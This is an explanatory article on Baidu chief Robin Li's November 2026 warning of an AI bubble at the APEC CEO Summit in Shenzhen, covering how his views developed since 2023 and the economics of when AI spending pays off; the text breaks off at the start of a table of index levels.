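# Robin Li's AI bubble warning at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, November 2026

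## What Robin Li said in Shenzhen

On 17 November 2026 Robin Li, the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, warned business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen of a possible AI bubble. An AI bubble is investment in artificial intelligence, or a level of share prices, that the eventual profits from AI cannot justify. Li said that most companies that use AI have not seen a clear rise in revenue or profit. If that problem stays unsolved, he said, "the concern that AI might be a bubble could well become a reality", in the English wording of Reuters' *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026).

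Baidu made its name with a search engine and the advertising around it. Some people call it the "Chinese Google", as AFP's *Le patron du géant chinois Baidu pointe le risque de «bulle»* (2026) does. It now also develops AI, rents out computing power and runs a driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, which had reached 30 cities by October 2026, according to Phoenix's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). The day before Li spoke, Baidu had reported that quarterly revenue was down 1 per cent but revenue from AI cloud infrastructure was up 94 per cent. EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026) reported these figures alongside his warning. Li's own company therefore has a good deal of money in AI.

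APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, is a group of 21 economies around the Pacific, including the United States, China and Japan, whose governments meet to discuss trade and growth. Its leaders meet every year, and China hosted in 2026, with the leaders due in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The CEO Summit is the accompanying business event. It ran on 17 and 18 November at Shenzhen's Qianhai convention centre under the theme "To Prosper and Win the Future Together", according to the official programme in Global Times' *CATL, Baidu, Google and Boeing among global firms set to attend Shenzhen* (2026). More than 2,000 people from politics and business attended, from all 21 APEC economies and 13 others, as Gao (2026) reported in *最激动人心、最具创造力、最紧迫*. US companies made up nearly a fifth of the foreign participants, by the organiser's count in Stan (2026), *China's tech bosses and Musk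 head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit*.

When Li warned of a bubble, Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, was about to publish its first quarterly results since Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were to meet in Shenzhen two days later, and AFP expected them to discuss the risks of AI.

### Two sessions in one morning

Li spoke at two sessions that day, once in Chinese and once in English, according to The Paper's *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期* (2026), the fullest account of his remarks. Like most outlets, The Paper combined his remarks from the two sessions, and it did not report which language he used in each. The business news outlet Caixin published a separate story on each session, so most of the remarks can be matched to the session where he made them.

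The first session was the summit's opening business dialogue, on the Asia-Pacific economic outlook and opportunities for cooperation. Tian Wei of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN moderated. Li shared the stage with Robin Zeng, the founder of the battery maker CATL, Simon Trott, who runs the mining company Rio Tinto, and Suzanne Clark, the head of the US Chamber of Commerce. He divided the AI industry into four layers and gave driverless taxis as his example of what AI is for. Both Caixin's *AI应用带来合作机遇* (2026) and People's Finance's *百度集团董事长李彦宏：AI的最终价值在应用层* (2026) report that he described the four layers in this dialogue.

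The second session was a panel on building an open and inclusive AI ecosystem. The other speakers were Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree; Michael Miebach of Mastercard; Liao Lin of the bank ICBC; and Mohamed Kande of the accounting firm PwC. Caixin's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构* (2026) indicates that during this panel Li gave the bubble warning, complained about slow adoption and chose "most urgent" to sum up the year. Phoenix's *李彦宏警告AI泡沫风险* (2026) also places the warning there.

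Li made two other remarks that could have come from either session. Reuters reported that he mentioned Baidu's new "Token Exchange", a marketplace that connects sellers of AI tokens directly with companies and individuals and is meant to ease shortages of computing power. He also said that AI was turning Baidu from a company with few physical assets into one that must keep buying expensive equipment.

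### The four layers

Li's bottom layer is chips, chiefly GPUs (graphics processing units), which do the arithmetic that AI requires. The second layer is cloud infrastructure, the data centres through which customers use those chips. A GPU cloud is a business that rents out AI chips and the computers around them. The third layer is models, programs that have learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, computer code or predictions. The top layer is applications, the products and uses in which AI does work for a person or a company. Li said that competition is fiercest in the lower layers, but that the value has to come from the top one.

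Li also refers repeatedly to tokens and agents. A token is the small unit of text or other data that a model reads or writes, and suppliers usually bill by the token. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database.

According to Caixin, Li said that only the use of AI inside companies and other organisations, the top layer, releases the value of everything underneath. This is a stronger claim than saying that the top layer is the best business. On this view, a chip has little value of its own. It is valuable because a data centre can rent it out to run a model, and the model is valuable because somebody uses it.

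Li called the driverless taxi the perfect example, according to Pearl River News' *李彦宏称AI的终极价值在应用* (2026). It uses chips and cloud infrastructure, and its software, which once followed rules, now relies on AI. Li said that more than a million people die in road accidents every year, and that driverless taxis in service have a safety record about ten times as good as that of human drivers. None of the reports gives data to support that ratio. Li hoped more governments would open their roads, and mentioned tests in Hong Kong and in London, the latter with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Phoenix adds two smaller examples: faster drug development and more efficient production of short video dramas.

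The companies that make the dramas gain first. The taxi example is about safer roads, which benefit passengers and everyone else on the street, but an investor can't tell from that whether the taxi company makes money.

Zeng then asked whether today's models are good enough. Li answered that in science AI is getting better at improving itself, and that it works very diligently on a problem once somebody states it clearly (Lin, 2026, *APEC观察｜如何让AI惠及更多人*). In the panel he said outright that the models were already strong, so he must attribute weak returns to something else.

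### "Most urgent"

The panel opened with a game in which each speaker had to sum up AI in 2026 with a phrase beginning with "most". Gao reported that Wang chose "most exciting" and Miebach "most creative". Li chose "most urgent", referring to the need to find the right uses for AI.

Li began his explanation by saying that investment had grown for three years, perhaps doubling or more each year, and that companies had spent a great deal on computing power. *“最激动人心”与“最紧迫”* (Hu and Liu, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, reports these remarks. Li offered the growth rate as a rough impression, but doubling every year for three years would make investment eight times as large.

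Li saw other signs of heat in the lower layers, according to Caixin. New models were arriving quickly, cloud infrastructure rents had recently risen, and token consumption was growing fast, partly because many companies had bought allowances for their staff. Yet Li said that the "diffusion" of AI into applications was below expectations. The two observations are consistent only if diffusion means more than the volume of use. Employees can use all the tokens their company buys them without AI entering the work that brings in its income. Li did not say whose expectations he meant, and no report gives a number for them.

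Li then asked whether all the companies that use AI see their revenue or profits go up, and said that most do not yet. His warning depends on this claim, for which he cited no survey and gave no percentage.

He said part of the remedy lies in how companies organise their work, and he compared the present with the years when factories had electric motors but no assembly line. He did not suggest that anyone should spend less. Securities Times' *让人工智能更好惠及企业发展与民众生活* (2026) quotes him as saying that the broad trend of AI is unstoppable and that AI's share of revenue will keep rising. The quotation does not specify whose revenue, but Phoenix took him to mean Baidu's own. According to The Paper, he finished his remarks at the round table by urging everyone to use the most advanced AI as early as possible.

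### One warning, several wordings

The substance of the warning is the same across the reports, but the wording differs, and some of the differences change the meaning. The table shows how five reports worded it. The French and Chinese wording is given in translation.

| Account | If ... | then ... |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "we fail to address this" | the concern about a bubble "could well become a reality" |
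| AFP | we do not manage to solve this problem | what everyone dreads "could well become reality" |
| Hu and Liu | we cannot solve this problem | the bubble people worry about "may become reality" |
| The Paper | this problem stays unsolved | AI "may turn into a bubble" |
| Caixin | most companies have no profit growth after adopting AI | AI "has a bubble" |

In the first four reports, Li says that something has gone wrong and that a bubble could form if the industry does not correct it. Caixin's paraphrase contains no "could" or "may", and its condition is something Li had just described as already true. Anyone who took that sentence literally, and accepted that most companies have gained nothing so far, would have to conclude that the bubble is already here. The four reports that quote Li directly do not support that much bolder claim. Caixin's reporter was probably just being brief.

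A sixth version, in Shenzhen TV's *李彦宏：如果企业用了AI但利润却没涨 AI泡沫就有可能成真* (2026), helps to settle what Li meant. There, the danger arises if companies adopt AI to become more efficient and everyone finds in the end that revenue and profit have not risen. The words "in the end" are important because Li was talking about a lasting disappointment, and a poor year or two would not be enough.

The reports also differ on how many companies he meant. Reuters, AFP and Yicai use "most", while The Paper uses "many". "Most" has more sources, and it is also much easier to prove wrong, since "many" would still be true if a majority of companies were doing well out of AI.

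It is unclear whether Li gave the warning in Chinese or English, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact wording of the English quotations. They vary between outlets, as translations do, which suggests that he spoke in Chinese. But Caixin printed the English word "diffusion" beside the Chinese one, as a reporter might after hearing it in English.

Li did not predict a crash, give a date or probability, or mention share prices in any of these versions. He also did not make clear what the bubble would consist of. AFP wrote in its summary that colossal investments risk feeding a bubble, but in the words it quotes, the fear is that AI itself is one. The most natural reading is that he meant spending, since he had just been talking about how fast it was growing.

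### The argument in steps

Li did not lay out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it is not hard to reconstruct:

1. The value of AI is realised in applications.
2. Adoption there lags behind expectations.
3. Most companies that adopt AI do not earn more from it.
4. Spending that never raises its customers' earnings is a bubble.

It follows that if the third premise stays true for good, and of nearly all customers, the spending on AI is a bubble. (If a minority of customers gained enough, their payments might cover the cost for everybody.)

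Li asserted the first three premises on the day. He did not state the fourth, but the warning depends on it, because a chipmaker gets its money whether or not the buyer ever profits. The four layers suggest why he might think the fourth premise is true. Companies at the top pay for applications, and those payments have to cover the models, the data centres and the chips. Customers who never gain anything will eventually stop paying, leaving no revenue to justify what the lower layers have spent.

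The second and third premises are slightly at odds. If companies have barely begun to use AI in earnest, it is unsurprising that they have not earned more from it, and their results so far are a poor guide to what they will earn later. Wide use without higher earnings would be far worse news for investors. Li made both complaints, but he did not say how much he attributes the lack of earnings to limited use.

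The word "value" is also ambiguous. In the opening dialogue, Li's example of value was fewer road deaths, but in the panel he was asking about revenue and profit. Reuters reported him as saying that value needs to be "captured" at the application layer, which in economics means that a firm keeps some of the benefit as profit. Caixin's version has applications "releasing" value, which could mean a benefit to anybody. A driverless taxi could save many lives and still lose money for the company that runs it. Only value in the sense of profit is relevant to the fourth premise, which is about earnings.

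## Li's applications-first position from 2023 to 2026

Li had held his first premise, that the value of AI comes from applications, for three years when he repeated it in Shenzhen. He kept that view throughout, though he changed his mind about open models, how far China trailed the United States and what sort of bubble to expect.

### Too many models

On 15 November 2023, Li spoke at the X-Lake Forum, an annual event in Shenzhen. Chinese companies were then racing to match ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had launched a year earlier. Li cited a third-party report that they had released 238 large language models, the type behind such chatbots, by October, up from 79 in June. "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models," he said, according to Deng (2023), in *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models*. He asked the government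 for policies that would encourage applications.

Li compared a large model to an operating system. Developers need a few operating systems to write programs for, but they gain little from the hundredth. According to Reuters' *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources*, he said industries, companies and even cities were stocking up on chips and building computing centres to train their own models from scratch. He called this an enormous waste of social resources. He was objecting to duplication, so his complaint would apply even if all 238 models were good.

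Li may have been right, but Baidu stood to gain if other companies took his advice and built applications on its model instead of developing their own. Confino (2023) summarised his message as a call for big technology companies to direct their efforts elsewhere. Baidu had launched its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, that March, and a new version of the underlying model, Ernie 4.0, a month before the speech. According to Sun (2024) in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S.*, Li also said in the speech that most of the 200-odd Chinese models had few users, and implied that Ernie had far more.

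Li repeated the complaint in Beijing that December and added that companies should use models to improve their core business measures and stop worrying about scores on isolated tests. So he was already interested in customers' results in 2023, though he did not yet connect them with a bubble.

### The World AI Conference, July 2024

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, Li said that the best models were worthless without practical applications. According to DIGITIMES, he complained that the industry had spent a year announcing one "epic" update after another and asked, "but where are the practical applications?"

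Li's examples, according to *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024), included a model that could handle an express delivery order in 19 seconds instead of the usual three minutes, and AI that was writing about 30 per cent of Baidu's code. These are gains in speed and output. They don't show whether the delivery company earned more, which Li would ask about in 2026.

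Li was most optimistic about agents and expected more than a million of them in fields such as healthcare, finance and farming. That September, in a closed-door speech, he said that few companies shared Baidu's view of agents as the most important direction for large models. Agents were attractive because they were easy to build. He said that many people had accepted his advice to work on applications but did not know how to start.

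### A bubble in which 1 per cent stand out

In October 2024 Li told a Harvard Business Review conference that AI was in an "inevitable bubble" like the dot-com bubble of the 1990s. "Probably one percent of the companies will stand out and become huge," he said, according to Slashdot's *AI 'Bubble' Will Burst 99% of Players, Says Baidu CEO* (2024), which reproduced the quotation from the technology site The Register.

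The headline makes a stronger claim than the quotation. A company can survive for decades without becoming huge, so Li's words do not imply that the other 99 per cent will fail. Au, however, reported it as a prediction about survival, and added that Li saw the same pattern of euphoria followed by a burst in every earlier wave of technology. According to TechSpot, Li expected many AI products to prove false innovations with no lasting market, and thought the market was already quieter and healthier than in previous years.

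This relaxed view of a bubble can be reasonable. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of 100 start-ups. If 99 fail and the last ends up worth $5 billion, the investors as a group have still turned $1 billion into $5 billion. In 2024 Li described a high failure rate, which is compatible with AI paying off handsomely overall, whereas in 2026 he warned that it might never do so.

### The inverted pyramid

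Li repeated his case for applications at Create, Baidu's developer conference, in Wuhan on 25 April 2025. Without applications, he said, models and chips are "essentially meaningless", however advanced (TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*). But he conceded that better models, while making new applications possible, can also make existing ones obsolete by learning to do their job unaided. TechNode (2025) reported that he advised developers who wanted to avoid this to find the right use, pick the right model and learn a little about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular task.

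At Baidu World, Baidu's annual showcase, on 13 November 2025, Li said the AI industry had been a pyramid in which chipmakers at the bottom took most of the value and each layer above took less. *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips* (Fan, 2025) reports that he called this unhealthy and unsustainable. He wanted an inverted pyramid, in which models should produce ten times as much value as chipmakers earn and applications a hundred times as much, according to Huanqiu's *李彦宏:AI产业结构正转变为健康的“倒金字塔”* (2025).

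At the same conference, he told Time magazine that in the existing pyramid, models realised "probably one-tenth" of the value that chips did, and applications even less. The interview appeared two months later in *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). The table compares the two pyramids, with the value at the chip layer set to 1.

| Layer | Existing pyramid (Campbell) | Inverted pyramid (Huanqiu) |
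|---|---|---|
| Applications | less than 0.1 | 100 |
| Models | about 0.1 | 10 |
| Chips | 1 | 1 |

To get from one to the other, applications would have to grow more than a thousandfold relative to chips. Baidu's English press release (2025) gave a different ratio, with applications creating 100 times the value of *models*. If models produce ten times the value of chips, applications would be worth a thousand times as much as chips. Li is very unlikely to have meant either version as a forecast, because if chipmakers earned $100 billion in a year, even the smaller ratio of 100 times the value of chips would require $10 trillion from applications, nearly a tenth of the world's economic output.

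The industry would be sustainable if revenue from applications were slightly above the cost of the layers underneath, which is far less than the hundredfold figure. That figure is more plausible if "value" includes benefits that nobody pays for, such as safer roads, but investors can't recover their money from those.

Baidu said in its release that the industry was already "shifting" towards the inverted pyramid, but Li told Campbell that "right now it's a pyramid". The inverted pyramid is therefore best read as a goal. Baidu also unveiled two new chips and a new model, Ernie 5.0, on the day of Li's speech, so he was not proposing that the company leave the lower layers.

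### From an inevitable bubble to an avoidable one

In the Time interview, Li also spoke about a bubble in a new way. He expected only a few foundation models (the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on) to survive, but many companies to succeed at the application layer. He said the best opportunities had to be in applications "because otherwise, this is going to be just a bubble", which would burst sooner or later.

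By November 2025, a year before the APEC summit, Li was saying that a bubble depended on what happened to applications, though a year earlier he had called it inevitable. His reason was that the application layer must create much more value "in order to sustain the investment in models, in chips, and so on". That is very close to the premise he left unstated in Shenzhen, that spending is a bubble if it never raises customers' earnings.

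The two positions can be reconciled, since the failure of most AI start-ups may be inevitable even if it is uncertain whether AI as a whole will earn back what investors have put in. But Li used the word "bubble" for both and did not explain the difference. When Campbell asked whether the United States was stuck in a bubble, throwing money at research without attending to the gains, Li would not say so and called American investment in cutting-edge technology "good, too".

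In the interview, Li said that avoiding a bubble depended on the success of companies making applications. In Shenzhen in 2026, he shifted the condition to their customers, saying that companies using AI had to earn more. This second condition is harder to meet, because a software company can sell well for some years to customers who gain nothing but have not yet cancelled. It is also a better test of whether the sales will last.

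Li's urgency was also new. He had sounded pleased in May 2026 at that year's Create, where he said of agents that, for the first time, "what really made AI go viral was not the model ...", as TechNode (2026) reported. GMT8 Press' *Baidu Q1 Results Highlight AI Growth* reports that around the same time, when Baidu published its first-quarter results, he predicted that people would pay for agents and applications and that this market would be larger than the market for tokens. Six months later he was noticeably gloomier, telling the APEC summit that the spread of applications was below expectations. His May and November remarks can both be true, since a product can be very popular with enthusiasts before most companies have found a use for it.

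Li also changed how he proposed to measure success. At Create he argued that the number of tokens AI consumes reflects only its cost, and that the industry should instead count "daily active agents", the agents at work on a given day. He predicted that this number would one day exceed 10 billion. Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026) reported that in his view agents represent actual value. But an agent counts as active even if nobody uses its work. Li modelled the measure on "daily active users", the standard count for mobile apps, although in Shanghai two years earlier he had been dismissive of applications focused only on that count. Revenue and profit, which he asked about in November, are much better measures of what a customer gains.

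Li had already begun to explain why the gains might be slow. In May he said the biggest challenge for companies was connecting their data, workflows and systems so that AI could work within them. At Baidu World on 12 November 2026, five days before the warning, he went further and described the next act of AI as the "intelligent organisation", a company redesigned around AI.

### The reversal on open models

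Li has been much less consistent on whether a company should give its models away. Developers of closed models keep them private and charge for access, while developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the models.

In April 2024 Li told Baidu's staff that open models made little sense, for three reasons. First, he argued that only a company that makes money can attract computing power and talent, and "being closed source allows us to make money," as he said in the memo that TechNode (2024) quoted. Second, he held that an open model has to be larger to match a closed one, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. Third, he thought the comparison with open software such as Linux was mistaken, because programmers can read and improve Linux's code, but nobody can look at a model's weights and see why they are as they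 are. According to *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024), his example was Llama, Meta's open model, which outsiders could use but Meta had essentially developed alone.

Zhou Hongyi, who runs the cybersecurity company 360, called the claim that open models are inferior "nonsense", according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024).

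DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shook the technology industry with its open models in January 2025. In mid-February Baidu announced that it would open its next model, Ernie 4.5. On an earnings call a few days later, Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", because people try a free model out of curiosity (Li Dan (2025), *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*). By mid-March Baidu had made its chatbot free and put DeepSeek's R1 model into its own search engine, according to Fortune (2025). On 30 June it released ten Ernie 4.5 models under a licence that allows commercial use (TechNode (2025)). SiliconANGLE (2025) rightly called this a dramatic change of policy. Baidu (2025) announced another open model that September.

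The change was only partial. VentureBeat noted that Ernie 5.0 was proprietary at its launch in November 2025. That month Li told Campbell that he did not think open source was "the key for value creation", and repeated a version of his old objection that outsiders who have the weights but not the training data cannot reproduce the model. He said the best model is whichever one suits the application and creates much more value than it costs.

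Li gave up his opposition to open models within ten months, once a competitor had shown what they could do. Throughout, he held that models are worthless without applications. That view was compatible with both defending closed models and giving models away, so his consistency is weak evidence that he is right. Testing the view would require seeing where the profits go or whether customers gain.

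### How his predictions turned out

DeepSeek was also awkward for Li because he had predicted in September 2024 that the gap between Chinese models and OpenAI's would probably widen. Four months later, according to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek was forcing companies and investors to rethink the path to AI. By November 2025 Li was saying that China was some years behind on chips but "not that far behind on the model level".

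DeepSeek's success also counts against Li's 2023 speech. If DeepSeek had followed his advice, it would have built an application on someone else's model, and Baidu would have had no R1 to put into its search engine. Li could fairly reply that one success does not show that the other couple of hundred models were worth building, but nobody knew beforehand which model-maker would succeed. Discussing DeepSeek in Dubai in February 2025, Li himself said, "Innovation can't be planned." His remarks about the dot-com bubble also weaken his case against building so many models. If 99 disappointing companies are acceptable for the sake of one great one, it is hard to see why many mediocre models are not.

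Baidu was the first of China's big technology companies to launch a rival to ChatGPT, but chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot AI soon became more popular, and developers around the world paid more attention to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Li expects only a few foundation models to remain, but this has not happened yet. He told Campbell that new ones were still appearing almost every week.

At the October 2024 conference, Li said that the problem of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, had "pretty much been solved". Six months later, however, Baidu was promoting its new models partly as a remedy for them. Li also guessed that AI would take 10 to 30 years to displace human jobs, but by November 2025 he was speaking of "downward pressure for employment" in the near term.

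Li's 1 per cent prediction cannot be tested because he gave no date and did not say which companies he was counting. The burst he called inevitable had not happened by November 2026, when he still described the bubble as a possibility.

Li's judgment was best on agents, especially those that write software. He bet on agents in 2024, when by his own account few companies shared his view, and two years later they were the products drawing the most attention. By November 2025 people had made more than 400,000 applications with Baidu's Miaoda, which builds software from a plain-language description. By May 2026 Miaoda was reportedly writing about 90 per cent of its own code.

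Coding agents are good evidence that people want AI that does a job for them, but weaker evidence that the profit will go to a separate application layer. Two of the best-known, Claude Code and Codex, come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also make the underlying models, so customers' payments do not show which layer earned the money. A company that builds a coding agent on another company's model faces the danger Li described in Wuhan, that the next model will make its product unnecessary.

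## What would make AI spending a bubble

Li has never defined an AI bubble exactly. Some people mean that AI shares are overpriced, and others mean that companies have built too many data centres. Li worries that end customers gain too little from AI to keep paying for it. Any of these can happen without the other two.

### Overpriced shares

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. A dollar of profit next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. The present value of all the future profits is therefore

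V = F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + F₃/(1 + r)³ + ...

where F₁ is the profit that shareholders can expect to take out of the company in the first year, F₂ the profit in the second year and so on, and r is the yearly return they require. Shares are in a bubble when their total price is well above V.

Nobody can observe V, since it depends on forecasts, and it can fall even if the forecasts stay the same. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $46 today if investors require 8 per cent a year, but only $39 if they require 10 per cent. Kui Yingchun (2026), in *重估AI*, draws this distinction about the fall in AI shares: either the reasoning behind the industry has broken down, or investors still believe it but have changed their minds about the timing, cost and risk.

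A crash does not prove that the earlier price was foolish. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, $100 billion is a fair price, even though buyers will lose everything nine times out of ten. Li was talking about what companies find "in the end", so he would presumably still call it a bubble if the company turned out to be worth nothing.

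Shares can be too expensive even if the business is sound. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was profitable in 2000 and several times as profitable 20 years later, but its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

### Overbuilding

Overbuilding means installing equipment that can never earn back its cost, and it can happen without a stock market. The Chinese cities that Li criticised in 2023 for stockpiling chips, for example, could waste their money even though they have no shares for investors to overprice.

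Britain's railway boom of the 1840s combined overbuilding with overpriced shares. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost more than half their value by 1850. Companies built competing lines that split the traffic, and many lines cost more than their promoters had promised. But passengers and freight customers found the railways useful and kept paying to use them for generations.

American telecom companies made a similar mistake with fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that it was doubling roughly once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight. Engineers were also learning to send far more data down each strand. By the early 2000s traffic was still growing, but most of the new fibre lay unused, prices had collapsed,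 and Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the biggest builders, had gone bankrupt.

In both booms, investors lost fortunes on products that customers valued, so neither is a good precedent for Li's warning. If AI repeats the history of fibre, companies that use AI could do very well while the owners of data centres go bankrupt.

### Customers who stop paying

In theory, Li's kind of bubble can also occur alone. Companies might subscribe to AI for five years because their competitors do, see no benefit and cancel. If data-centre owners had recovered their costs by then and stopped building in time, only the customers would have lost money. Share prices need not have been too high either, if investors had expected the cancellations. In practice, builders and investors are unlikely to be so well prepared, so they would probably lose money too.

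Economists call the demand for AI chips derived demand, because almost nobody wants a chip except for what it helps to produce. In the long run, chip sales therefore depend on what users of applications will pay. Liu Zhengning and Lin Yingqi (2026) describe how this works in the United States in *美国AI调整*. Companies such as Anthropic buy computing power to train and run models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build data centres to supply it, and they buy the chips from Nvidia and its competitors. Liu and Lin argue that this spending can continue only if the model companies' recurring revenue grows enough to cover their computing bills.

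In the short run, chip sales are only loosely tied to what customers pay for AI, because companies order chips for the customers they expect to have. Chipmakers also support newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave, according to Liu and Lin. A chipmaker that helps its customers buy chips can report strong sales for a while before anyone has paid to use them.

Derived demand also makes chip orders much less stable than the use of AI. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 chips, replaces a fifth of them each year and is adding 50,000 more, so it orders 70,000 that year. If it stops growing the next year, it orders only 30,000, to replace a fifth of its 150,000 chips. Its orders have fallen by 57 per cent, although every chip is still in use and it has lost no customers. A chipmaker's shares can therefore fall sharply on news that growth is slowing, even if investors still think AI is useful.

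### What $100 billion of equipment has to earn

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips and data centres. The equipment lasts five years and is then worth nothing, and investors require a return of 10 per cent a year. Running costs such as electricity and staff take 40 per cent of revenue. Revenue is the same each year and arrives at year-end, and there are no taxes.

1. One dollar a year for five years, discounted at 10 per cent, is worth $3.79 today. To be worth $100 billion, the yearly payments left after running costs must be 100 ÷ 3.79, or about $26.4 billion.
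2. Those payments are 60 per cent of revenue, so revenue must be 26.4 ÷ 0.6, or about $44 billion a year.
3. If customers hand over half of what they gain from AI, they must gain about $88 billion a year.

Li's concern is with the third step. If customers gained only $44 billion a year from AI, they would pay all of it to suppliers and have no reason to keep buying. The share of the gain that customers pay is a guess, and the required gain depends heavily on it. If competition among AI suppliers lets customers keep three-quarters of the gain, the gain must reach $176 billion a year to cover the cost of the equipment.

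Now suppose customers take two years longer than planned to find uses for AI. The equipment ages in the meantime, so it earns revenue only in its third, fourth and fifth years. It must then earn about $81 billion a year, 84 per cent more than without the delay, and customers must gain about $162 billion a year.

Most of that increase comes from the lost years of use, because chips stored in a warehouse become outdated as better ones appear. If they didn't, and could still run for a full five years once installed, the owner would need about $53 billion a year, including the extra interest.

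The table changes the equipment's life and leaves the other assumptions as they were.

| Life of equipment | Revenue needed a year, no delay | Revenue needed a year, two-year delay | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $44bn | $81bn | 84% |
| 20 years | $20bn | $25bn | 26% |

Fibre and railway track last for decades, so they could still be used when customers eventually came, even if their first owners couldn't hold out that long. AI chips don't stay useful nearly as long. Buildings and power connections outlast the chips, so a data centre as a whole falls between the two rows. The chips' short life is the best argument for Li's choice of "most urgent", though he didn't make that argument.

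Fast growth in spending raises the revenue companies need. Li guessed that AI investment had at least doubled each year. If companies spend $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion in three successive years, they need about $308 billion of revenue a year from the fourth year to pay for all of it. If revenue grows more slowly than the amount needed, the gap widens quickly, even while spending and revenue are both rising.

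### Can spending pay if customers' profits never rise?

Li's warning in Shenzhen depends on the premise that AI spending is a bubble if it never raises the earnings of AI companies' customers. This is false as stated, because competition can force those customers to pass the whole gain on to consumers.

For example, delivery companies might charge $10.50 for a parcel and spend $10 delivering it. If AI costs them 50 cents a parcel and cuts their other costs to $8, they make a larger profit at first, but they then compete for customers until the price falls to $9.

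| Per parcel | Before AI | Every company uses AI | One company gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10.50 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| AI bill | none | $0.50 | none |
| Other costs | $10.00 | $8.00 | $10.00 |
| Profit | $0.50 | $0.50 | −$1.00 |

Profit per parcel is back where it started and revenue per parcel has fallen, so AI has failed Li's test of whether revenue or profit goes up. Yet no company can afford to cancel, because a company that did would lose a dollar on every parcel. The AI supplier can count on its 50 cents per parcel, and senders save $1.50.

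Something like this may be happening in the Chinese short dramas that Li has praised as a use of AI. The publisher Chinese Online reported that its operating costs for the first three quarters of 2026 fell by 33 per cent, partly because it had switched some overseas dramas to AI production, according to Securities Times' *算力降温，应用升温！* (2026). But producers added about 222,000 AI dramas and animated dramas on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in the first half of the year. With so many titles competing for viewers, producers are unlikely to keep all the savings.

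The premise would be better if it compared what a customer earns with AI to what it would earn if it gave up AI while its competitors kept using it. If the difference is less than the cost of supplying the AI, the spending can't last. This difference is much harder to measure than a change in profit, because nobody can observe what the same company would have earned without AI. Rising profits are still good evidence that customers gain from AI, but flat profits are weak evidence that they don't.

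Early AI spending could also prove to be a bubble even if AI eventually succeeds. Early adopters may spend years learning how to use AI before their profits rise. Li's premise allows for this delay because he said "in the end", but the investors who paid for the first generation of chips might not recover their money, since the chips could wear out before customers were ready to pay for their use.

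Higher profits for customers are not enough to prevent a bubble either. Users of cheap fibre gained a great deal, partly because the companies that laid it could not charge enough to recover their costs. Li's test is a useful warning sign, but it could signal a bubble where there is none or miss a real one.

### The share-price correction of November 2026

Investors were already worried when Li spoke. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, set a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell repeatedly. Cailian Press' *美股收盘* (2026) reported that the index was rising again on 3 November, and that Morgan Stanley's analysts thought a pullback in US shares since June was nearly over.

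Two days later the Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent, its worst day since April 2025. That left it nearly 12 per cent below its record, more than the 10 per cent fall that investors call a correction. An index of chipmakers fell 12 per cent that day, Nvidia 9 per cent and its competitor AMD 17 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet, which own data centres but have other large businesses, fell only 2.2 per cent each.

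The immediate cause of the fall was investors' fear that the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections by a wide margin, would hold up the building of data centres. UBS estimated that pauses could put about 30 per cent of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk. *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (Associated Press, 2026) explained that fewer data centres would mean fewer purchases of chips and electricity, which is another example of derived demand. But the fall is poor evidence for Li's view, because a ban on building would hurt chipmakers even if all AI customers were satisfied with what they bought.

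By 10 November the Nasdaq was only about 1 per cent below its level of a week earlier, but selling then resumed, and the index lost 2.5 per cent on 16 November, the day before Li's warning. On 20 November Nvidia fell 14 per cent, to more than 40 per cent below its October peak, after reports that the US securities regulator was examining its accounts (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). Shares recovered around the end of the month (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026), then fell again on 4 December after news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). The table gives closing levels, with those for 10 November from Eastmoney's *全球市场* (2026).

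| Date | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Source |
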